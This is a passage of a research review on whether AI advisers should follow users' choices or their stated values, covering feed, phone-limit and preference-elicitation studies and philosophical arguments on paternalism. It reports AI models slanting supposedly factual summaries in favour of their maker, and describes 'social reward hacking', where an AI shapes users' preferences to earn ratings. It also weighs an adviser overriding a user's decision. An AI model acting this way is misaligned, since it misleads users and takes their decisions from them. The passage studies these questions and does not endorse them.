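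Advice may have only a small effect on real donors. In Cheung's experiment, it did not detectably change what people gave, even though the odds of advisers sharing their own donation preferences were about three times as high for chatbots as for human advisers.

An adviser can also favour one side while appearing only to supply facts. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a choice much like the woman's. A user with an interesting job is offered a better-paid but less interesting one, and asks what research has found about the importance of interesting work. The researchers varied only the names of the two employers. All the Claude models tested described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, than when the user already worked there.

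Part of the bias came from which studies Claude Fable 5 cited. When Anthropic was making the offer, 50 per cent of its answers mentioned a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It did acknowledge a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an Anthropic offer. Most other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT models showed no bias towards their own company on this question, and Gemini had a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

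A model's choices can reflect its preferences even when it is asked to choose at random. When users asked GPT-5.5 to pick between two weekend activities at random, the activities it picked most often were largely those it had rated highest in a separate test (a correlation of 0.82). Giving it a tool that flipped a coin reduced the correlation to 0.14. A user who is indifferent between two jobs would therefore do better to flip a coin than to ask the model to pick one at random.

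When neither the user nor the model's values settle a choice, agents may use simple rules. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that customer ratings and prices strongly affected agents' choices in more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. GPT-4o Mini was among the models least sensitive to ratings, but ratings still affected its choices more than four times as much as they affected people's. An agent's purchases are therefore a poor record of what its user values, and an agent that learned from them would partly be learning its own tendencies.

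### Which parts of the job models can do

An adviser has to learn what the user wants, apply that knowledge, keep it up to date and notice when it conflicts with what the user does. Current models can partly do each of these.

| Part of the job | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | Turning a dozen choices into a usable description | Finding the value behind choices that a surface feature explains equally well |
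| Applying | Keeping to a numerical limit | Following a trade-off, or setting a preference aside when it does not fit |
| Updating | Using a change that the user states | Inferring a change from an event in the user's life |
| Noticing conflict | Describing a change of position when asked | Raising it unasked while still doing what the user wants |

Eliciting values has the least evidence. Claude wrote good descriptions from people's choices, but none of these experiments measured how well a model can interview someone about what matters to them. Applying values has the most evidence and some of the clearest failures, including in models released in 2026. For updating, the simplest remedy is to ask the user, since one sentence from them helped more than any method of searching old conversations.

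Models can detect more conflicts than they usually point out. A developer can therefore have the agent check for a conflict as a separate step before it acts, and show the user the result along with the unaltered email or order she asked for. She can then see both any objection and whether the agent followed her instruction.

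## Field studies and surveys of what people want

Researchers studying real users, unlike those working with simulated ones, have to ask people what they want or watch what they do, and the two methods often give different answers. Most of the field evidence comes from social media feeds.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

A feed that ranks posts by engagement predicts which ones a user will like, share, reply to or linger on, and shows those first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking also gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm had picked for them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then reviewed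 these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent), which emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

The table shows how much the algorithm's picks differed from the newest posts, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
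| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, so engagement partly reflected what they wanted. For political posts, ranking by engagement did worse than showing the newest posts. The political posts the algorithm picked were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 each), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

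Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest. Compared with the engagement feed, its posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, made readers happier, and were less partisan and less hostile. The simulation can't test whether users would be more satisfied with this feed, because the researchers picked the posts using the same ratings that would measure satisfaction.

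The third feed was less hostile almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore show them less of what their opponents think. The simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of less hostile ones, the feed became less hostile without showing readers more posts from their own side.

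We can conclude that the algorithm fails its users on politics only if we assume that their ratings are closer to their reflective preferences than their clicks are. Anwar and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of temptation. The assumption is plausible, but paid participants may also be unwilling to admit that they enjoy a fight.

A person's actions can also conflict with each other. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in the posts they saw. The researchers used a language model to label each post for 19 values, such as tradition or caring. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that the posts expressed values in exactly the user's order of priority, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

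| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| That the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| That the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| That the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| That the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted in line with their stated values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them, although in a replication its alignment with Republicans' values was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch, since people often reply in order to argue, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions were replies, but if every other action counted as much as a like, that weighting would give replies two-thirds of the total influence. The explanation is tentative because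 the researchers had only 961 actions from 149 people, which implies about 65 replies.

An adviser that learns from behaviour has to decide which behaviour shows what the user wants. If the woman with two job offers sends her assistant six long messages complaining about job B's commute, the assistant could mistake them for strong interest in job B.

### Limits people set on themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults on the choices people make about their own later choices. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

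A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. An app closed when its time ran out. Most people could then give themselves more time, in many cases only after a wait of up to 20 minutes, but some could not extend the limit at all. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. If everyone had kept to their limits, use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual fall was smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Use of the six main apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, and about 12 of those minutes went to other apps.

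Separately, the researchers offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Combining the two treatments allowed them to separate habit from self-control problems. In their model, someone planning ahead values *x* minutes of use at *u*(*x*). Once the phone is in their hand, the same person chooses as if the value were

*u*(*x*) + *γx*

where *γ* is the strength of temptation. If *γ* is zero, people do what they planned, and a limit can only get in the way. Habit is a stock of past use that makes current use more appealing. A fraction *ρ* carries over from each three-week period to the next:

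next stock = *ρ* × (current stock + current use)

Demand for limits is evidence of temptation, because a person with a strong habit and no temptation would use the phone a lot and be content with that. The evidence of habit comes from the payments, which cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. After the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. The most likely remaining difference between the groups was how much they had recently used their phones.

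Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they measured from the limits, because the estimate depends on a model in which less use today weakens the habit tomorrow. If weaker habits add that much, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week, though fading motivation could have hidden the growth.

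In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An adviser that corrected everyone's choices for the average amount of temptation would be wrong about both groups. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms.

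### Why a limit is different evidence

Survey answers about phone use don't commit people to anything, and people may say what sounds responsible. Their ordinary use shows what they do when tempted. When people set a limit on their use, they make a real choice beforehand, knowing it will stop them from doing something they will want to do. They can also learn from living with the limit and remove it if they dislike the result. The limits people choose are closer to a reflective preference than their survey answers or their ordinary use.

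In choices that had a small chance of being carried out, participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, although 42 per cent would have given up nothing. A survey alone would have been misleading, because only 23 per cent said at the start that they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, far fewer than the share who later kept them. Part of that difference probably arose because the researchers guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

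The evidence has weaknesses. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit in the morning and extends it at night has made two real choices, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank one above the other. Later self-reports give some support to the morning choice. People with limits said their actual use was closer to their ideal, and they were more positive about how their phones affected their lives. Their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

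The absence of a limit also proves little, because people who don't expect to be tempted have no reason to ask for one. People without limits or payments repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps.

A personal agent could collect this kind of evidence about jobs. Before any offers arrive, it could ask the woman whether she wants it to delay every acceptance by two days. If she agrees, and keeps the rule after it has held up an acceptance she was eager to send, she has shown that she wants protection from her own haste, which the agent couldn't learn from her weight of 0.5 on family time.

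### Feeds that follow the user's instructions

Language models can now rank posts according to a plain-language description, so a feed can act on stated values directly. But people leave a lot out when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer could help. All 400 participants described a feed they would like. Some then answered an interviewer's questions about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of post they wanted or disliked. The rest got similar prompts as written instructions and wrote a second description alone. Everyone then compared feeds of real posts built from their two descriptions.

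| How people made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written prompts | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, which is some of the missing evidence that a model can draw out what matters to a person. It also seems to have changed how people judged the results. Those interviewed rated even their first feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. Some complained that the feed had become repetitive or drifted off topic. The interviewer did not know which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for kinds of posts that hardly existed. Similarly, an adviser that helps the woman describe her ideal job in detail could leave her with a description that no vacancy matches.

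The experiment lasted one session of about 40 minutes, so it cannot show whether anyone would keep using such a feed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 users of the social network Bluesky for several weeks. The users found new material, filtered out toxic or irrelevant posts and felt more in control, but building the feeds took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work and others found it a strain. Their comments suggested combining instructed feeds with engagement-based ones.

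Users also have to keep their instructions up to date. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports two studies, with seven and then ten people, in which participants adjusted a Bluesky feed while reading it. In the second study, seven of the ten participants saw the system misjudge why they had reacted to a post, since a "show less" button doesn't record whether the problem is the topic, the author or the tone. Participants reacted to posts as they read and corrected their stored preferences later. Goyal and colleagues call the work of clearing out rules that no longer match what the user wants "preference debt". A personal agent that collects remarks for months will build up preference debt too.

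The first study also found that people treated two kinds of instruction differently, using filters as firm requirements and weights as matters of degree. One participant avoided filters for fear of missing something, while another liked them because their effect was "binary". For the woman, a salary that covers the mortgage would be a filter.

The largest test comes from Meta. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can take typed or spoken instructions, but the live experiment used only one-tap reasons for disliking a post. Some were standard, such as "spam", and a language model wrote others to suit the post. The experiment ran for several months with adult users in the United States and Canada. People chose the tailored reasons 76 per cent of the time and the standard ones 24 per cent. When the system used the reasons to re-rank the feed, dismissals fell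 by 1.7 per cent and dislikes by 2.7 per cent. Collecting the reasons without acting on them produced no significant improvement in either.

Those effects are small, partly because few people volunteer feedback and everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking. Another result from Xu and colleagues is stronger evidence for asking users about their interests. Meta's existing model uses past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to press "show less". Its high-end predictions were almost the same for posts that fitted the user's stated interests (0.208) as for posts that conflicted with them (0.199). The users' statements therefore contained information missing from the model's predictions.

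A company that follows what users say they want may lose money. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter, where a group of users with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day, and from Meta, where partly chronological feeds cut time on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent. Platforms that sell advertising therefore have a reason to prefer engagement, whatever users say they want. There is some evidence that following users' stated wishes can also help a company. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. The developer of an adviser sold by subscription has less reason to maximise the time people spend on it, but still wants them to renew.

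The stakes are also lower for a feed than for an adviser. A bad post wastes only a few seconds, so a feed can learn from thousands of small mistakes, but the woman will accept only one job. The feeds in these tests also never told users that they had asked for one thing and clicked on another. The results help show whether a system should act on what people ask for or what they click on, but they don't show whether people want to be told when the two conflict.

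### What people ask of an AI

Researchers can ask people that question directly in surveys, but the answers depend on the wording. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey, part of the PRISM dataset, asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to "describe what characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit", in two to five sentences. The researchers then coded which values people asked for or rejected in each answer.

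| Value | Asked for it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Prudence, such as admitting doubt or asking clarifying questions | 18% | 0% |
| Adapting to the user or the situation | 12% | 1% |
| Behaving like a human | 9% | 5% |
| Obedience | 5% | Under 1% |
| Influencing users or being biased | 1% | 18% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people mentioned, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular facts that they thought AI models were suppressing.

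Half of the respondents in the table asked for the truth and only 5 per cent asked for obedience, but this does not establish that people prefer an adviser that speaks up. People answering an open question write down what comes to mind, and someone who assumes that software does as it is told has no reason to say so. Leaving obedience out therefore does not mean they opposed it. The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain, because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, and one of them noted that seeing a language model's labels beforehand had made her quicker to notice obedience.

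It is equally unclear whether the 18 per cent who rejected influence would accept such an adviser. Some objected to political or commercial bias, and others wanted the AI to leave decisions to the human. An adviser that tells the woman her weights favour job A, then accepts job B for her as she asked, might satisfy both groups. It might also annoy someone who regards the reminder as pressure. The responses also predate consumer agents such as Muse and Dots, so most respondents were probably thinking of a program that answers questions.

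If a survey asks whether an assistant should challenge its user or follow instructions, people who want it to object and then comply have no way to answer. A better survey would first ask whose decision the assistant should carry out, and then whether it should mention a conflict. Many PRISM respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request, so a third question could ask whether the assistant should mention conflicts by default or only when the user turns that on.

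Even a well-worded survey would only collect more stated values. The woman may ask her assistant in January to warn her when she is about to go against her priorities, then dismiss every warning until November. She would then have a value–choice gap about the warnings themselves, and her assistant could not tell whether they were unwelcome or only badly timed. The phone experiment suggests a better measure than asking her again. A developer could let users switch on warnings in advance, make them just as easy to switch off, and count how many people keep them on after the assistant has objected to something they wanted.

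## Arguments for deference and for paternalism, and the rules developers have written

If most users kept such warnings switched on, a developer would know that people want to hear about conflicts, but not whether an adviser may override a user's choice, for example by turning down job B for a woman who picked it. Philosophers and economists have long argued about when doctors, governments and friends may override a person's choice, and AI developers have now published rules for their own models.

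### Six things an adviser could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could be designed to follow. The table applies them to the woman's order to accept job B. The policy matches in the last column are inferences and not part of Gabriel's list.

| What the AI follows | What that means for the woman | Closest policy |
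|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Accept job B" | Follow the choice |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the order, which probably assumes that she hasn't missed anything important | Follow the choice and voice a concern |
| Revealed preferences | Whatever her choices imply, including past ones | Follow the choices |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Ask before acting |
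| Interests or well-being | The job that is better for her, whether or not she agrees | Accept whichever job the adviser judges better |
| Values | What is morally right, which could include her children's claims on her time | Depends on the moral view |

Gabriel finds fault with every option. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally, people's choices can be ill-informed or harmful, and people disagree about what is good for someone. He concludes that AI should follow principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Such principles help most when different people's interests conflict, but the woman's conflict is mainly with herself.

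Her weights don't have their own row because the "values" in Gabriel's list are moral standards, while her weights are priorities for a job. An adviser that accepts job A because of her weights therefore needs a further argument. It could treat the weights as a standing instruction that overrides her latest one, though most people expect the latest one to count. Or it could argue that her weights are better evidence than her choice is of what she would want if she were informed. That is an assumption about the facts, and a poor one when her weights favour job A so narrowly.

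### The case for acting on stated values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. They argued that people apply their moral principles badly because they lack information, can't work through every consequence and have biases they don't notice. The advisor would take a person's own principles, gather the relevant facts and report which option fits those principles best. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but the advisor's verdicts would depend on its user's principles.

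They argue that this would make people more autonomous, since someone who acts on her principles governs herself better than someone swayed by a mood or an advertisement. But their program would only advise the woman that job A fits her weights better, and she could ignore the advice. Their argument does not support having the program send the letter for her.

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a welfare-based case for choice engines, AI systems that help people choose products such as cars or appliances while correcting for missing information and for the harm people do to their future selves. Part of their appeal is that they can treat people differently, so a choice engine could give a health warning only to people who would benefit. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes research in which health warnings for sugary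 drinks had little effect on people with self-control problems and more effect on people without them, who disliked the labels.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler test such interventions by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 paper, Sunstein divided the cases into three groups. In the first, people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, like a driver using satellite navigation. In the second, people have a self-control problem and know it. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the intervention itself shapes what they later prefer, and the test doesn't give a single answer.

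The woman could belong to any of these groups. A year after choosing, she may be glad of her free evenings if she took job A, or just as glad of the money if she took job B. Either job would then make her better off as judged by herself, so an adviser that had accepted either one for her could cite her satisfaction as proof that it was right.

Prior consent is a firmer basis. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They accept that this could turn into paternalism, particularly if a system has hidden views about the good life and pushes users towards them. To guard against this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, from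 "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They also want people to be able to choose a system that just follows instructions.

On this view, the assistant's grounds for intervening depend on whether the woman asked for help in keeping to her priorities. Telling it that family time matters most describes her values but doesn't ask it to stop her when she does something else. If she had also written "don't let me take a job with worse hours just because it pays more", the assistant would have much better grounds for holding back the acceptance of job B, at least until it had reminded her.

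Laukkonen and colleagues compare good AI guidance to the advice of a lawyer or doctor, where the client benefits from the expert's superior knowledge but makes the final choice. They call this "scaffolded autonomy". The comparison supports giving strong advice but not overriding the client's decision. A lawyer who settled a case against the client's instructions would be in serious trouble, even if the settlement was good.

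### Objections to holding people to their words

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised an assumption behind much of this work. They argued that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational self with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. If this were right, removing the distortions would reveal what the person really wants.

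Infante and colleagues' main example, borrowed from Thaler and Sunstein, is a cafeteria customer who tends to take whatever is displayed most prominently. She picks cake one day and fruit another. They point out that she may have made no mistake on either day. She can know everything relevant about both foods and reason perfectly well, while her desire for each still varies with how it is displayed. Correcting her errors would then leave her choice as dependent on the display as before.

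If they are right, the woman may have no reflective preference between the two jobs for an adviser to discover. That would equally undermine the claim that her weights reveal her true self and the claim that her choice does. Sugden concludes that economists should care about people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. This favours letting her take job B because the decision is hers, whether or not B satisfies some deeper preference.

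A defender of stated values can drop the claim that they reveal an inner self and still support advisers that act on them. People ask others to hold them to their plans without supposing that those plans reveal a hidden preference. For example, someone who asks a friend before a party to take her car keys is giving an instruction about later that night. This argument supports the policy only for people who have made such a request, so it again depends on consent.

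Another objection is that a stated value may come from social pressure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Similarly, the woman may have said she put family first because she expected to be judged as a mother if she didn't. Edelman and colleagues also warn that people may express their values as slogans. A phrase like "Family Values" may signal a political side or stand for a considered view about children's welfare, and the text alone doesn't show which.

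Their remedy is to record values with more structure. In one approach they describe, a value is a criterion that a person attends to when choosing and cares about for its own sake, so "getting rich" would usually not count. They propose "value-stewardship agents" that would help users clarify such criteria. When a user mentions healthy living, the agent might learn that she cares about vitality and joy in movement, and stop trying to optimise her blood test results.

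In the example of the two jobs, this approach could remove the conflict altogether. If "family time" turns out to mean being able to reach the school quickly when a child is ill, job B, with its office ten minutes away, may satisfy it better than job A with its shorter hours. The adviser could not have learned this from her weight of 0.5, but could learn it by asking what a good week with her children looks like. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, and they leave open how to check whether an agent that helps people think about their values is subtly manipulating them.

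Even sincere and well-described values may not be settled enough to enforce. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an assistant normally needs a goal to assist with, but people facing big decisions are often still forming one. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used "opting" for transformative, hard-to-reverse choices that a person makes knowing which other life she is giving up. Someone can also drift into a new life without confronting the choice. Ji worries that a ranked list from an AI can make drifting look like opting.

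The woman may never have had a job that left her evenings free, so she can't be sure whether she would find them restful or dull. Having them could also change how much she values her career. Scores of 6.7 and 6.1 make her future look more predictable than it is. Ji asks for "existential honesty", meaning that a system should acknowledge what prediction can't settle. An adviser could easily do this by adding that its scores assume she will care about the same things in two years. But leaving a job is easier than undoing the most drastic life choices, such as having a child, so the problem is less severe for her.

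The last objection is that an adviser with a complete record could bring up every resolution a person had abandoned. Friends forget most of what people tell them, which lets people try out an ambition and quietly drop it. An adviser that acted on its record would be closer to a supervisor than an assistant. If people knew that any remark might later bind them, they would probably also say less, or say only what they were willing to have enforced, and the adviser would lose the candid statements that made its help valuable.

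A user can limit this if she decides which statements count as rules and can withdraw them. A rule gives her little protection if she can cancel it the moment it bothers her, but if she can never cancel it, she may be stuck with a rule she no longer wants. One compromise is a delay, like the one on changes to the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues studied. The agent would enforce the delay, and she could still take job B afterward.

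### The case for deference

The classic argument for leaving people alone is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others, but that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him, try to persuade him or plead with him, but they must let him decide. Mill was writing about laws and social pressure, and an agent that the woman can switch off is neither. But the agent controls her correspondence with two employers, so it has real power over her in that small area.

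Mill gave several reasons, and some apply better than others to an AI adviser. One is that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does. The woman knows about the school and the manager she dislikes, and her adviser may not. This reason weakens as the adviser learns more. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of a person does at least as well by following its own inferences as by obeying.

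Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, much as they develop muscles. A woman whose assistant has made every hard decision for ten years may be bad at making the next one herself. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) raise a modern version of this concern in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, suggesting that an AI system might deliberately make its help less convenient at times so that people keep their skills. The risk of losing skills is a reason not to override her choices, but also a reason not to give her a recommendation every time, even if the recommendations are always right.

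Another reason for deference applies even when the adviser is right. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's position in the 1980s, compared a person's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory. A neighbouring country has no right to take over, even if it would govern better. Likewise, an adviser that correctly turns down job B has still made a decision that belonged to her.

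How much that has to matter depends on how confident the adviser is and on what telling her would achieve. Let *L* again be the loss from ending up in the wrong job, and let *c* be the cost to her of being overridden, whatever the result. For a rough estimate, suppose disclosure corrects 47 per cent of mistaken choices and reverses 20 per cent of good ones. These are the rates at which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit sensible rules and the opposites of those rules, respectively.

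| Chance that picking B was a mistake | Follow silently | Follow and disclose | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30*L* | 0.30*L* | 0.70*L* + *c* |
| 70% | 0.70*L* | 0.43*L* | 0.30*L* + *c* |
| 90% | 0.90*L* | 0.50*L* | 0.10*L* + *c* |

In the middle row, for example, the loss with disclosure is (0.7 × 0.53) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.43. If being overridden did her no harm, an adviser should override her whenever it was more than about 60 per cent sure that she was wrong. At 90 per cent confidence, it should let her decide only if that harm, *c*, is more than 0.4*L*. So anyone who would let her take job B against the advice of a very confident and reliable adviser must place a high value on her making the decision herself. The top row also gives a reason for the adviser to be restrained in speaking, because when she is probably right, disclosure talks her out of good choices about as often as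 it corrects bad ones. These percentages come from choices between lotteries, and people may be harder to sway about a job.

Mill held that a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the bystander should warn him and let him cross. By the same reasoning, an agent can fairly hold a user's acceptance of a job offer for an hour while it tells her about a clause on weekend work that she has probably not read. The reasoning doesn't extend to the weight she gave her family, because she already knows what she said about that.

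### Whose impulses an adviser defers to

Deference looks less respectful if the choice isn't really the person's own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. On his account, an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it is moved by a force other than his own will. An assistant that fetched the drug whenever he asked would be deferring to the addiction. This account lends support to relying on stated values, since a person's considered statement of her priorities may express the higher-level desire.

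Someone else may also have produced the woman's impulse. Edelman and colleagues argue that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. If the recruiter for job B put the salary in large type and the hours in a footnote, an agent that simply carries out the woman's choice lets that tactic succeed. Deference then favors the people who profit from some of her desires over the woman herself, even though it treats her desires equally.

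The agent can be one of those influences. Kirk and colleagues coin the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that serve its short-term goals, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. An assistant that earns good ratings by praising her ambition could gradually make her more career-minded without anyone intending it, and would then be deferring to a preference it had helped to create. People are also more willing to take advice from those they feel close to, so the risk grows the longer the relationship lasts.

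Kirk and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a trade-off between present and future selves, and ask whether an AI should serve a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. They don't give a general answer, but they suggest that an assistant could help someone change by offering relevant information and sound arguments, if the person wants that.

Rejecting influenced choices is difficult because stated values are influenced too. The woman's parents, her friends and her adviser's earlier questions all helped produce the weight of 0.5. If outside influence disqualified a preference, she would have none left. Ashton and Franklin offer a more usable standard based on people's preferences about how their preferences change. She may welcome the influence of a colleague who has worked at job B's company but resent the influence of an advertisement's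 layout. An adviser could tell her that the advertisement gave the salary far more space than the hours, and let her decide whether that affected her.

### When telling becomes steering

Accepting job B and mentioning the conflict can still be paternalistic. Paternalism includes steering a person as well as overriding her, and a true statement can steer her. Otherwise the approach seems to satisfy both sides, because she gets the job she picked and hears what her weights imply. Mill would have approved, since he thought people should reason with each other.

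The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic, when the speaker doubts that she can find or weigh them herself and when they crowd out her own thinking. An AI adviser that comments only when it rates her choice as bad implies that kind of doubt. An adviser that reports every gap between her stated values and her choices above a size she has set implies less of this doubt, because she decides what it reports.

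An adviser may give a user information when it first mentions that her weights favour job A. If she acknowledges this and still wants job B, a second mention gives her no new information and can change her mind only by wearing her down. Repeating the point is justified if something has changed, such as a revised contract with longer hours. Repeated requests for a decision may also add to her doubts, as they may have done in the career programme that Nepal and colleagues studied.

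An adviser can raise a conflict too early or too late. If it tells a user that job A is ahead while she is still reading the offers, it interrupts the thinking that would have made the decision hers. If it waits until ten minutes before the employer's deadline, she won't have time to consider the conflict properly and may act out of panic. The best time is probably after she has reached a view but while she can still change it. The adviser then also has a record of what she thought before it spoke.

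Framing can steer a choice even when every word is true. Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a nearby restaurant. The delivery app displays a large sign showing what is most popular today, and the customer orders that instead, out of a fear of missing out that would fade with a moment's thought. Similarly, "you are about to give up four evenings a month with your children" and "your scores put job A slightly ahead" could both accurately describe the woman's decision but would affect her differently.

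Being open about a persuasion technique doesn't make it harmless. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. An adviser that added "I'm describing this in terms of your children because that tends to persuade people" would be honest but still manipulative.

A developer can test for steering by swapping the jobs, so that the woman picks A while her weights favour B by the same margin. An unbiased adviser should mention the conflict as early, as often and as strongly as in the original case. If it mentions the conflict when her choice sacrifices family time but not when it sacrifices pay, it is promoting its own view of a good life and presenting it as hers. This test would miss a bias that affected both versions equally, such as a general tendency to exaggerate small gaps.

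### Agents that ask instead of nudging

Koralus argues that people need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but that an AI that arranges their options for them risks becoming "autocomplete for life". He would avoid much of this problem by building agents that ask questions. Sunstein usually replies to critics of nudging that every choice has some arrangement, so some nudging is unavoidable. Koralus answers that people make many choices much the same way however the options are described, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one built to produce a result.

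He also thinks personalised nudges are harder to hold to account than public ones. Everyone can see and argue about a warning printed on a bottle, but if each person's AI nudges differently, people have no common experience to discuss. He doubts anyone would buy an agent that confronts them with warnings they dislike. The phone experiment suggests some people would buy something similar, since most participants kept limits on their own phone use. They had set those limits themselves, which supports his broader point about who is in control.

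Koralus models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has faced the main questions and can hold a view in spite of them, without trying to win the student over to a position. He says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning, if it would survive an appropriate range of questions. On this account, when a question changes a person's mind, the new view is still her own if the question helped her towards such a judgement, no matter who asked it.

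The adviser would ask the woman what job B has that A lacks, how she would feel about the hours after a year, and whether the salary would change anything she does. If she still wants B, her choice has passed a test that comparing weighted totals doesn't provide. Koralus also recognises a limit on questioning. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether better friends are eating at another table. An adviser that kept asking a contented employee whether she had thought about other jobs would make her life worse.

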